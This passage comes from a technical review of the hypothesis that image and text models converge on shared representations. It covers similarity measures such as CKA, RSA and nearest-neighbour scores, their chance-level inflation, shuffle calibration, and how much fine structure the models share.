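Allowing any linear map also makes it too easy to find agreement. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) cites a result by Kornblith and colleagues that a similarity measure that ignores invertible linear maps generally can't distinguish one model from another when each vector has at least as many dimensions as there are test inputs. If a researcher tests 1,000 pictures on models with 4,096-dimensional vectors, some linear map will almost always fit perfectly, even if the models have nothing in common. The paper concludes that nobody can judge whether the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is true without specifying which differences between models to ignore.

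The exact objective also affects what two learners share. Shi and colleagues prove, for a simplified mathematical model, that learners with different contrastive objectives can rank all distances in the same order but differ in the distances themselves, because each learns a different increasing function of the same relation. Their tests within that model mostly confirmed the theory, but several results on trained networks that did not meet its assumptions went against it.

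In some cases, two perfect learners need not share anything. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (Li, 2026) examines a proof that certain joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) agree up to a rotation. They train by making the representations of two views match. The objective also requires each coordinate to have mean 0 and variance 1 and to be uncorrelated with the others, which stops the network from giving every input the same vector.

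If both views always show the same event, and each view identifies it completely, then any function of the event that meets the requirement gives a perfect match. In the weather example, one learner with a single coordinate could assign $\sqrt{2}$ to light rain, $-\sqrt{2}$ to heavy rain and 0 to dry weather. Another could assign 1 to both kinds of rain and −1 to dry weather. Both reach the best possible score, but the correlation between their coordinates is zero. The sign of the first coordinate doesn't separate all rain from dry weather, and the second coordinate doesn't distinguish light rain from heavy rain.

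Li's result is consistent with the proof, which assumes that the best solution is unique up to a rotation. The result shows that this assumption fails when the pairs contain only views of the same event and the learner has too few dimensions to represent every distinction between events. The best solution is unique again if the pairs also join different events and some distinctions carry over between views more reliably than the rest, because representing those distinctions then gives a better solution. For premise 3, the pairs a learner trains on can therefore matter as much as the information in each observation.

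### Shared attributes in place of shared co-occurrence

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that PMI explains the similarity between real models, for four reasons:

- Different datasets and modalities may have different PMI tables. Photographs of kitchens usually show a floor, for instance, but recipes hardly ever mention one.
- The table covers billions of items, while representations typically have at most about 4,000 dimensions. A good fit is possible only if the table has a much simpler structure than its size suggests, and Bangachev and colleagues know of no evidence that it does.
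- Many contrastive models also learn a scaling factor, the temperature, during training, and this changes which solutions are best.
- It is unclear what the derivation has to do with language models and other models that don't train by contrasting pairs.

In place of the PMI table they put a relation between objects and attributes. Each object has a small number of attributes out of a very large stock, and a model represents the object approximately as a weighted sum of the directions for those attributes:

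$$f(X) = A\,(z(X) \odot m(X)) + \eta(X).$$

The list $z(X)$ contains a 1 for each attribute the object has and a 0 for each one it lacks. It depends only on the object, so all models share it. The weights $m(X)$, the matrix $A$ of attribute directions and the error $\eta(X)$ can differ from model to model. The symbol $\odot$ means that each entry of $z$ multiplies the corresponding entry of $m$.

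Suppose a dog has the attributes furry, four-legged, canine and tame, and a wolf has the first three plus wild. If the attribute directions are perpendicular and every weight is 0.5, the inner product of dog and wolf is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and the inner product of dog and lorry is 0 because they share no attributes. Another model might give "tame" more weight and "furry" less, which would change the numbers but still leave the wolf much closer to the dog than the lorry is. This could explain why Gröger and colleagues found that models agree about near neighbours but not about overall geometry.

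Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They applied these to 30 sets of representations of captioned photographs, from image models, text models and models trained on both. In most comparisons, particularly between modalities, nearest neighbours matched more closely across models when computed from these few directions than from the original vectors. In a separate test of text models, agreement was higher for common English words than for rare ones. The shortfall was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the word's frequency, as expected if it came from having too few examples.

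These results fit the proposal, although the largest models had only 4 billion parameters and sparse autoencoders don't always recover meaningful attributes. The proposal also leaves part of premise 3 unexplained. It makes $z(X)$ depend only on the object, so it assumes that all models use the same attributes rather than showing that separately trained models would choose the same ones. Still, it gives a more plausible account than the PMI table does of what the models' agreement might consist of.

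### Agreement that comes from similar training

Models might also converge because people train them in similar ways. The post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares this to convergent evolution. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have similar bodies because they all needed to swim fast and efficiently. But the shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same water, have no spine and look very different. On this view, learners form the same abstractions when they have similar data, goals and computational limits, and may stop doing so when one of these changes.

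Some of the pressures are nearly universal. Computation uses energy, so any learner benefits from compact descriptions. An apple has about $10^{25}$ degrees of freedom, but a learner can usually treat it as one object with a position and a momentum. The post therefore predicts that even aliens would have arithmetic, geometry and approximate objects. It predicts less agreement on concepts that depend on a learner's size, senses or way of life, unless the aliens study the Earth or learn from human data.

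The post accepts most of the evidence for convergence but disputes what it implies. Many similar learners may form the same concept because it reflects a feature of the world, or because of something the learners have in common. One commenter replied that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use few resources, are close to universal, and that learners with different senses should still share many abstractions. Another reply, in the discussion of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, was that the convergent evolution of wings and the physical laws of flight are aspects of the same phenomenon, since wings would not keep evolving if the laws did not favour them.

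Both replies are reasonable where the shared pressure comes from the world, but weaker where it comes from a habit of AI research, such as using similar architectures. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often set out to build systems that think like people, and that everyone favours methods that run well on current hardware. Researchers could separate the explanations by changing such conditions one at a time. An abstraction that still appears when the architecture, objective and sensor change is more likely to be a feature of the world than one that appears under only one combination of them.

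Shared training data is another cause of convergence. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI researcher who had trained many generative models and concluded that nearly all of them, whatever their architecture, end up at the same point when trained long enough on the same dataset. For models that share a dataset, convergence may show only that they have learned that dataset well.

Agreement between image models and text models seems more impressive because they are trained on different datasets. Phillip Isola, senior author on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, said in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that the models align "because they're both shadows of the same world".

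However, people produced both the images and the text. They built cameras to record the light that human eyes can see, pointed them at things they found interesting, and wrote about many of the same things, using words for objects of roughly human size. A vision model and a language model could both learn "car" because people photograph cars and write about them, which would not imply that every capable learner would do so. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would widen the range of data, but human instruments and interests would still determine what it contained.

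Captions and labels tie the two modalities even more closely. Someone who writes a caption chooses which objects in the picture to mention, and an image classifier learns to reproduce categories that people chose and named. Training on images without labels removes the influence of those categories, but not of the photographer's choices. The choice of test data also matters. Alexei Efros, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions used to compare models contain very similar information by design, whereas much of what we see is hard to put into words. His example was that people still visit art museums even though they could read the catalogue at home.

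This weakens the case that a learner with other sensors or other sources of data would find the same abstractions. Convergence is still just as useful for interpreting the concepts of systems trained on human data, as today's image and language models mostly are.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical form of the objection, arguing that similar internal structures do not by themselves show that two models represent the same thing in the world, because both may have learned the same spurious correlation. If every wolf in the training photographs stands in snow and every description of a wolf mentions snow, an image model and a text model could learn matching representations of "wolf-like animal in snow" rather than of wolves.

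### Features that predict well but that people do not use

Image classifiers can succeed at their task using different features from the ones people use. Many have tended to rely on texture where people rely on shape. This works because elephant skin in ordinary photographs nearly always belongs to an elephant. A classifier that used only texture would do well on such photographs, but it would label a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as "elephant", while most people would see a cat.

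The classifier's reliance on texture counts against the idea that every learner acquires the same set of abstractions. It fits more easily with the idea that learners draw from a limited set, because people also notice texture and have words for it, even if they give it less weight. The classifier might be using a different abstraction from that same limited set.

Adversarial images are harder to explain in this way. Someone starts with a photograph of an apple and slightly adjusts the pixels, choosing the changes that most affect the classifier's output. A person still sees an apple, perhaps with some faint noise, but the classifier labels it "toaster" with high confidence. One explanation is that the noise contains patterns that help predict labels in ordinary photographs, although people can't see them and tiny changes can reverse them. Researchers call these patterns non-robust features.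 If this explanation is right, the classifier uses information that is useful for prediction but corresponds to no human concept, and a text model is unlikely to learn it from captions.

Defenders of convergence can reply that such classifiers are too weak or too narrowly trained to count as counterexamples. Huh and colleagues' argument applies only to systems that perform well on many tasks, and they expect narrow systems to find shortcuts. Choosing from a fixed list of labels is a narrow task. A system that also had to predict how an animal moves, or recognise it from a drawing, would get less help from skin texture.

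*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses an experiment in which Fort and colleagues gave classifiers several copies of each image at different resolutions and required them to classify all the copies consistently. The classifiers became much harder to fool, and the changes that still fooled them made sense to people. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring the animal green and adding spikes.

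The experiment supports the view that more human-like features were already available in the images. But a constraint on how the classifier handles resolution brought them out, rather than a larger model or more tasks, so the experiment is only partial evidence for the pressures that Huh and colleagues describe. The post takes the result as evidence that human-like visual concepts depend on the architecture. One could also see the constraint as one the world imposes on any learner that moves around, since an elephant looks large from nearby and small from far away but remains an elephant. If so, a camera on a moving robot would restore a pressure that still photographs had hidden.

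Before the change, the classifiers agreed well with people on ordinary photographs, and researchers discovered how much the classifiers' concepts differed from people's only by deliberately looking for disagreements. An image model and a text model could likewise agree on ordinary captioned pictures while having very different concepts.

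## How similarity between two models is measured

Much of the evidence on whether image and text models agree consists of similarity scores calculated on captioned pictures. These scores are easy to misread because some measures give high values to models that have nothing in common.

### Comparing models through the items they represent

An image model might represent a photograph of a dog as a list of 768 numbers, while a language model represents the caption as a list of 4,096. Comparing the lists entry by entry would be pointless even if they had the same length, because training starts from random values and doesn't tie a concept to a particular position. The 17th entry might respond to fur in one model and to plural nouns in the other.

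Researchers can't compare the two models' vectors directly, so they compare which items each model treats as alike. They take $n$ pictures with captions, give the pictures to the image model and the captions to the text model, and calculate each model's kernel, the table of inner products between its representations. Row $i$ corresponds to the same scene in both tables, so the tables can be compared. Only the pairing of pictures with captions links the models, so a poor set of captions will lower the score however good the models are.

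### Three measures

The mutual nearest-neighbour score compares only the closest items. For each item $i$, let $N_X(i)$ be its $k$ nearest neighbours in one model and $N_Y(i)$ its $k$ nearest neighbours in the other. The score is the average share that the two sets have in common:

$$m_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_X(i) \cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose the three nearest neighbours of item $a$ are $\{b, c, d\}$ in the image model and $\{c, e, f\}$ in the text model. The sets share only $c$, so $a$ contributes 1/3. If the models were unrelated, each of the $k$ neighbours in one set would have a $k/(n-1)$ chance of appearing in the other, where $n$ is the number of items, so the expected score would also be $k/(n-1)$. For $k = 10$ among 1,024 items, that is 10/1,023, or about 0.01. The score doesn't account for the neighbours' distances or order, or for anything about the items outside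 the two sets.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every pair of items. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are one model's representations, after subtracting the average row, and let $Y$ be the same for the other model. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries. It ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating all of a model's vectors together, or enlarging them all equally, leaves it unchanged, but stretching them in one direction does not.

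CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the representations vary most. Suppose two models share one direction, with variance 10, that separates animals from vehicles. Each model also has 20 directions, with variance 1 each, that are unrelated to anything in the other model. CKA is then $10^2/(10^2 + 20 \times 1^2) = 0.83$, even though the unrelated directions account for two-thirds of the variance. A high CKA can therefore come from agreement on one broad distinction, and is weak evidence that the models agree on finer ones.

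Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, comes from neuroscience. One calculates the dissimilarity of every pair of items in each model, often as one minus the correlation between their vectors, and then checks whether the two models rank the pairs in the same order:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \rho_S(D_X, D_Y).$$

$D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the two lists of $n(n-1)/2$ dissimilarities, and $\rho_S$ is Spearman's correlation. Spearman's correlation depends only on ranks, so RSA uses the order of the dissimilarities but not their sizes. The score also depends little on close neighbours, because they make up a small share of the pairs. Among 1,024 items there are 523,776 pairs, and at most 10,240 of them, about 2%, join an item to one of its ten nearest neighbours.

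An invented example with six items shows how far the measures can diverge. Each model places the items along a single line:

| Item | Position in model 1 | Position in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 0 |
| wolf | 1 | 3 |
| cat | 3 | 1 |
| lorry | 20 | 20 |
| bus | 21 | 23 |
| bicycle | 23 | 21 |

Both models separate animals from vehicles, but every item's nearest neighbour differs between them, so the mutual nearest-neighbour score with $k = 1$ is 0. In contrast, CKA is 0.97 and RSA, calculated from the distances along the line, is 0.73.

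CKA can also be low when the neighbour score is high. Suppose one model puts dog and wolf at 0 and 1, lorry and bus at 10 and 11, and apple and pear at 20 and 21, and another model swaps the positions of the vehicles and the fruit. Every item keeps its nearest neighbour, so the neighbour score is 1, but CKA is only 0.25. For someone who wants to carry the concept "dog" between models, this pair of models looks much more promising than the previous pair, although its CKA is lower.

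### What Huh and colleagues measured

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another on 1,000 photographs of scenes from Places-365, using the mutual nearest-neighbour score with $k = 10$. They also tested each model on 19 image-classification tasks and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best performance among the 78. Models that solved more tasks were more similar to one another than the weak models were.

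The comparison separates skill from design poorly. Sixty of the models were versions of one older architecture, trained with closely related objectives, and many of them were trained only on synthetic images. Another 17 were vision transformers, a newer architecture, and some of these were much larger. If most of the strong models were transformers, part of their similarity could come from their shared architecture.

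To compare models across modalities, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models were trained in different ways. Some learned to classify images, and others learned to fill in hidden parts of an image. The DINOv2 models learned from unlabelled images by another method. The rest were versions of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions.

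Nobody knew in advance which layers would match, so Huh and colleagues calculated a similarity score for every pairing of a vision layer with a language layer and reported the highest. For the text, they averaged each layer's vectors over all the tokens in the caption. When they used only the last token's vector, they found no strong sign of similarity.

Language models that predicted text better were more similar to the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models were also more similar to language models. CLIP scored highest, as one would expect from its training on captions, and its score fell after further training on image classification. In a separate test, Huh and colleagues had a language model summarise long image descriptions into captions of various lengths. Longer captions gave higher similarity scores.

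The scores were low. The highest that Huh and colleagues mention is 0.16, meaning an image model and a text model shared on average 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours. That is about 16 times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. They left open whether 0.16 indicates strong similarity obscured by noise or poor similarity with major differences still to explain.

They chose this measure after first trying CKA, which showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They considered CKA too strict, since it may not matter exactly how similar a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates are. When they narrowed a hybrid of the two measures from all pairs to close neighbours, the trend became clearer. This is a sensible reason to look at neighbours, but it also means that they settled on the measure after seeing which ones showed a trend, so the result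 needed an independent check.

### Wide models score high by chance

Maria Brbić, one of the researchers who carried out that check, described their starting point in EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026). They asked why a measure should report that two random models are similar when neither has seen any data and they share no learned structure.

Random vectors in a space with very many dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another and almost equally far apart. In a wide representation, meaning one with many dimensions, each item is therefore similar to itself and about equally dissimilar to every other item. Two unrelated wide models will then have kernels that look alike, which gives them a high CKA score.

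The size of the effect can be derived for a simple case. Suppose two models each represent $n$ items with $d$ independent Gaussian features of variance 1, and each model's features are independent of the other's. Dividing $X^{\top}Y$, $X^{\top}X$ and $Y^{\top}Y$ by $n-1$ gives covariance matrices and leaves CKA unchanged.

1. Each of the $d^2$ covariances between a feature of one model and a feature of the other is zero on average, but chance makes its average square $1/(n-1)$. The numerator is therefore about $d^2/(n-1)$, a result that Gröger and colleagues prove.
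2. Within one model, each of the $d$ variances has an average square of $1 + 2/(n-1)$, and each of the $d(d-1)$ covariances has an average square of $1/(n-1)$. These add up to $d(n+d)/(n-1)$.
3. The denominator of CKA is the product of the square roots of two such sums, one for each model, so it is also about $d(n+d)/(n-1)$.

Dividing the numerator by the denominator gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{n+d}.$$

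The derivation treats the average of a ratio as the ratio of the averages, which is accurate when $n$ and $d$ are large. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes a formula for random matrices that serves as a check. The formula reduces to $d/(n+d+1)$ when the widths are equal.

With 1,024 items, two unrelated models of width 1,024 would have a CKA of about 0.5, and two of width 4,096 would have about 0.8. Larger models are usually wider, so CKA would rise with size even if no model had learned anything.

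Real features vary by different amounts, which makes the effect smaller. If the variances along a model's main directions are $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \ldots$, the same steps give a chance level of $D/(n+D)$, where $D = (\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$ is the effective number of directions. In the earlier example, with one direction of variance 10 and 20 directions of variance 1, $D$ is only 7.5. The chance level therefore depends on the representations and can't be calculated from the width alone.

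Gröger and colleagues also prove that if two models share a fixed amount of signal and the number of items stays the same, the CKA calculated from the sample approaches 1 as the models get wider, however small their true similarity is.

Murphy and colleagues demonstrated the problem with brain recordings. They compared image models with brain responses to the same pictures, then shuffled the responses so that they no longer matched the pictures. With magnetoencephalography, CKA was the same before and after shuffling. With functional MRI, it was only slightly higher in the correct order. Without the shuffled comparison, one could have concluded that the models and the brains represented pictures similarly.

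Debiased CKA largely corrects for this by leaving out each item's similarity to itself. In the same experiment, it was zero for shuffled and random data, and slightly positive for correctly ordered functional MRI data. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding random noise to language models' representations raised ordinary CKA but not the debiased version. However, *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) points out that the correction accounts for a limited sample of items but not for a limited sample of features. This limitation matters most for brains, where researchers can record only a small fraction of the neurons.

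Width affects the other two measures less. The chance level of the mutual nearest-neighbour score depends on $k$ and $n$ but not on width. RSA stayed near zero when Gröger and colleagues applied it to unrelated random data of increasing width.

### Deep models score high because researchers report the best layer

Reporting the highest score among all pairs of layers can also overstate the similarity between two models. Comparing a vision model with 24 layers to a language model with 32 produces 768 scores. Each contains some random variation, so the highest will usually be well above the average even if the models are unrelated. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so they get a higher maximum.

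Gröger and colleagues prove that for $M$ pairs of unrelated layers, the expected maximum is at most

$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ describes how widely the chance scores vary and $C$ is a constant. The limit grows slowly with $M$, and neighbouring layers are similar to each other, which reduces the effect further. But the inflation was visible when they simulated unrelated models with between 2 and 128 layers each. It also adds to the effect of width, since large models tend to be both wider and deeper.

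When researchers report the highest score across all pairs of layers, they need to correct that score, not just each pair's score separately. Even if every individual score is zero on average when there is no relationship, the highest of several hundred will still be positive.

### Removing both effects by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues measure the chance level directly, by breaking the link between pictures and captions and repeating the whole analysis:

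1. Calculate the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the highest, as in the original study.
2. Shuffle the captions at random, so that each picture is paired with an arbitrary caption. Use the same shuffle in every layer, calculate all the similarities again and keep the highest.
3. Repeat the second step several hundred times.
4. Put the real score together with the shuffled ones and find the threshold $\tau$ that about 95% of them do not exceed.
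5. Report the calibrated score,

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right),$$

where $s$ is the real score.

A calibrated score of 0 means that the real pairing did no better than the threshold, and perfect similarity still gives 1. Suppose two small models have a raw CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and two large ones have 0.84 with a threshold of 0.80. Both pairs have a calibrated score of 0.20, even though the large models' raw score is much higher.

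Shuffling changes only which caption goes with which picture. Each model keeps its width, number of layers and uneven spread of features, so the shuffled scores include any inflation these cause. Shuffling also works without a formula derived for each measure, and Gröger and colleagues have published code that accepts any similarity function.

The method assumes that captions are interchangeable when there is no real relationship. This assumption fails if the items come in groups, such as ten photographs of the same dog or several frames from one video. Researchers then have to shuffle in a way that preserves the groups.

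### What survives the correction

Gröger and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison on the same Wikipedia data, pairing each of 12 language models with each of 17 vision models, for 204 pairs. For each similarity measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's ability, before and after calibration.

| Measure | Correlation before | Correlation after |
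|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

(The Procrustes measure rotates one model's vectors to fit the other's as closely as possible and scores the remaining mismatch. Its values come from a smaller set of pairs, with DINOv2 as the only family of vision models.)

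The trends in overall geometry mostly disappeared, while the trends in neighbour agreement hardly changed. A comparison of language models with video models showed the same pattern, but neighbour agreement increased with ability only when the video models were large. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on "shared local neighborhood relationships", which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, because models with the same overall geometry must have the same neighbours, but those with the same neighbours can arrange their neighbourhoods very differently.

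Similarity no longer increased with ability, but all 204 pairs still had more overall similarity than chance would produce. The correlations also rest on less data than 204 pairs might suggest, because the differences in ability come from only 12 language models in three families. Unfortunately, the comparison omits RSA, which covers all pairs of items and had shown no inflation with width.

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether models agree on how close neighbours are, using a version of CKA that counts only pairs of items within a short range of each other. With the shortest range, raw scores were near 1, but calibrated scores fell to about zero, and most pairs of models were no more similar than chance. They infer that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. However, the test may be too insensitive to support that conclusion. If the range is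 so short that almost no two items fall within it, each kernel contains little except each item's similarity to itself, and the test would miss any agreement on distances.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, tested distances more gradually. They kept the neighbours that two models shared and reduced the credit for each according to how much the distances differed. If the distances are $D_X$ and $D_Y$, after putting both models on a common scale, a shared neighbour counts as

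$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X - \log D_Y|}{t}\right).$$

A smaller $t$ makes the test stricter. If the distances differ by 10%, the neighbour keeps 91% of its credit at $t = 1$, 39% at $t = 0.1$ and almost none at $t = 0.01$.

Across the same 204 pairs, the calibrated neighbour score kept 85.6% of its value at $t = 1$, 39.2% at $t = 0.1$ and 5.8% at $t = 0.01$. Some fall was inevitable, because the weighting can only reduce the score. The increase with model size also became weaker as the test became stricter, which is more informative. A value of 39.2% is about what would result if every distance differed by 10%, so distances in the two models roughly match. But distances in high-dimensional spaces tend to be similar anyway, which makes a rough match easy to achieve.

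You and colleagues dispute the other half of the Aristotelian conclusion, that convergence is only local. They argue that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once by comparing the nearest-neighbour score, a local measure of which items are linked, with CKA, a global measure of numerical similarities. To separate the two changes, they used a global measure that compares only links. It is based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total length. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of these that two models have in common. After calibration, all 204 model pairs scored above chance, and the scores generally rose with model size.

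The tree score is less global than it sounds, because it mostly repeats the local agreement that nearest-neighbour scores already measure. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of the links shared by image and text models. This would explain why the tree scores of You and colleagues correlated at 0.968 with their nearest-neighbour scores.

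Shi and colleagues have a stronger reason for leaving open whether overall geometry converges. When they compared fixed layers, either in the middle of the networks or at the end, instead of picking the best pair, the direction of the trend in CKA stayed the same after calibration. The answer therefore still depends on which layers and which measure one uses. On this collection of captioned pictures, agreement about close neighbours is well supported, but agreement about exact distances is much weaker.

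### What a comparison should report

A similarity score should be reported with a baseline, obtained by shuffling which inputs are paired across the two models and repeating the whole procedure, including any search for the best layers. Without this baseline, readers can't tell whether a CKA of 0.8 reflects close agreement or comes from two wide models with nothing in common. Readers can check how much the correction changed if the raw score and the threshold are reported along with the calibrated score.

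The number of items and the size of the neighbourhood, $k$, matter just as much. Among 1,024 items, raising $k$ from 10 to 100 raises the chance level from 0.01 to 0.10, so a score of 0.2 goes from twenty times chance to twice chance. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) found that changing $k$ altered the scores but not the ranking of different types of model pair, and that scores stayed fairly stable when the collection shrank. It cites *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), which found that as the collection grows, scores are stable if $k$ grows in proportion but fall sharply if $k$ stays small.

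Researchers also need to report how they turned each caption into a single vector, since a study that tried only the last token might have concluded that the models had almost nothing in common. They should report caption length for the same reason. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* confirmed on another dataset that shorter captions give lower scores for the same pictures and models.

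Reference scores would help interpret a value such as 0.16. Comparing two good image models, or two good text models, on the same items shows how much agreement is achievable within one modality. Models trained to match pictures with captions provide another reference score, but not necessarily an upper limit. In the same study, DINOv2 paired with a strong text model scored higher than CLIP, even though the two models had not been trained to match each other.

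A study should choose its measures before looking at the trends, and include at least one that is sensitive to close neighbours and one that covers the whole arrangement. It should also report how many separately trained models make up its pairs, since a thirteenth language model in the Wikipedia comparison would add 17 pairs but only one new level of language ability.

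## How much structure image models and text models share

The agreement about close neighbours described above comes from a collection of about a thousand captioned pictures. In a collection that small, there may be only one other car to match with a photograph of a Fiat seen from the front, so an image model and a text model will both match it to that car. A collection of millions contains thousands of cars, so the two models are likely to produce different matches, both sensible. The image model's closest match is likely to be a car photographed from the same angle, while the text model's is likely to be a caption about the same make, whatever the angle.

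In this example the models share coarse structure, because both group cars with cars, but not fine structure, because they order the cars differently. A score from a small collection mostly reflects coarse structure.

### Enlarging the collection

*Back into Plato's Cave*, by Sophia Koepke, Daniil Zverev, Shiry Ginosar and Alexei Efros, tests how fine-grained the agreement between image and text models is. They started with the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions that Huh and colleagues used, then searched for each item's neighbours in larger and larger collections, up to 15 million captioned pictures from the web. They mainly compared a DINOv2 image model with OpenLLaMA, a language model with 3 billion parameters.

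| Items to search | Neighbours counted ($k$) | Image–text score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 15 million | 10 | 0.008 | 0.0000007 |
| 15 million | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00000007 |

In the largest collection, less than 1% of an item's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models, on average. This is about 12,000 times the chance level, but any two models that can distinguish very different objects, such as a car and a castle, would easily beat chance.

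Two models of the same modality agree much more than an image model and a text model do. A small and a larger OpenLLaMA agreed on the single nearest neighbour for 59 to 62% of items, however large the collection. Two sizes of DINOv2 agreed for 35 to 45%. High agreement is easier for these sibling models because they learn from similar data in the same way. DINOv2 and CLIP, which learn in different ways, agreed less than the siblings did, but their agreement still held up far better than the image–text pair's. The fall in the image–text score therefore isn't just a general effect of enlarging the collection.

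The image–text score does stay roughly constant if $k$ grows with the collection so that it always covers the nearest 1% of items, or 150,000 neighbours among 15 million items. The two models match on which region of the collection an item belongs in about as well in a large collection as in a small one.

The models still agree somewhat at scales finer than the 1% level. If they agreed perfectly about an item's nearest 150,000 neighbours but ordered them independently, they would share about 10/150,000 of their ten nearest, a score of 0.00007. The actual score is more than a hundred times higher. However, Koepke and colleagues found that most of the matches in the larger collections were near-duplicates that their filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently. Some of the remaining agreement may therefore have little to do with concepts.

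They also tested several other explanations for the fall. It persisted when they reselected the best layers at each size, and when they used larger models or models from other families. It also persisted when they replaced the captions of a million Wikipedia pictures with descriptions averaging 478 words, although the descriptions raised the scores overall.

These results change how to read the conclusion of Gröger and colleagues, who found that neighbour agreement survives correction by shuffling and called it local. They used each item's 10 or 100 nearest neighbours out of 1,024, which is about 1% or 10% of the collection. In a varied collection of that size, an item's ten nearest neighbours may include everything of roughly the same kind. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that this "local" agreement is coarse. Their objection seems right, but it applies to the interpretation of the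 agreement, not to the shuffling correction.

### Whether stronger language models keep getting closer

Huh and colleagues' main evidence for convergence was that better language models were more similar to vision models. In the collection of a million pictures, this trend disappears at $k = 10$ and returns when $k$ covers the nearest 1%. So as language models improved, they became more similar to vision models in how they represent broad categories.

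Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend continues in newer models. They fitted a straight line relating benchmark performance to neighbour agreement for the 19 language models in Huh and colleagues' study, then used it to predict the agreement of 36 newer models. They scored the predictions with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than giving every model the average, and negative for worse ones.

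The line was somewhat predictive when ability was measured by predicting text (0.49) or completing everyday scenarios (0.30). It was not predictive for the four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, where values ranged from −0.58 for science questions to −1.75 for arithmetic. The newer models were better at these tasks than the older ones but no more similar to DINOv2.

The negative values show that the line fails, but its errors may still be small. If the new models all have nearly the same similarity score, even small errors produce a strongly negative $R^2$. The partial success on the other two benchmarks depends on which models are grouped together and how similarity is measured. When Koepke and colleagues tested base models separately from models with further training in following instructions or reasoning, the line did worse than predicting the average score on all six benchmarks for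 both groups. It also failed on all six when they replaced neighbour agreement with RSA or CKA, corrected by shuffling.

The study compared language models with only four sizes of one image model, DINOv2, and none of the 55 models had more than about 70 billion parameters. The scores might rise again with a better image model. The result counts against a simple rule that language models become more like vision models as they become more capable, but it doesn't show what happens when both improve together.

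### Agreement between and within categories

ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people have sorted into 1,000 categories, lets researchers separate the two kinds of structure. Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini describe each photograph at several lengths, from a short sentence to more than 1,000 words. They then compared DINOv2 with 12 language models given the descriptions.

The ceiling is the agreement between two good image models on the same photographs, measured by RSA. It was about 0.95 for two models of the same family and 0.82 for a DINOv2 model and a DINOv3 model. The table gives the agreement between image and text models as a share of this ceiling.

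| Measure | What it mainly reflects | Share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | the largest directions of variation | 83–92% |
| RSA, all pairs of photographs | the whole order of distances | 51–58% |
| RSA, within each category | the order among photographs of one kind | 77–85% |
| RSA, category averages | the arrangement of the categories | about 84% |

(The last value compares a score of 0.79 with 0.94 for the pair of vision models that agreed least.)

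Koepke and colleagues conclude that the modalities share a coarse layout but organise fine structure differently. In support of this, the models look more similar under CKA than under RSA. RSA between image and text was 0.75 when they kept only the three directions with the most variation in each model's representations, and 0.55 when they kept all the directions. Those three directions contain only about 30% of the variation but receive 80% of the weight in CKA, which explains why CKA makes the models look so similar.

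Adding the remaining directions brings each model's distances closer to that model's own full ordering, so these directions contain something the model represents consistently, not noise. When the same test compares two image models or two text models, agreement falls by no more than 0.02.

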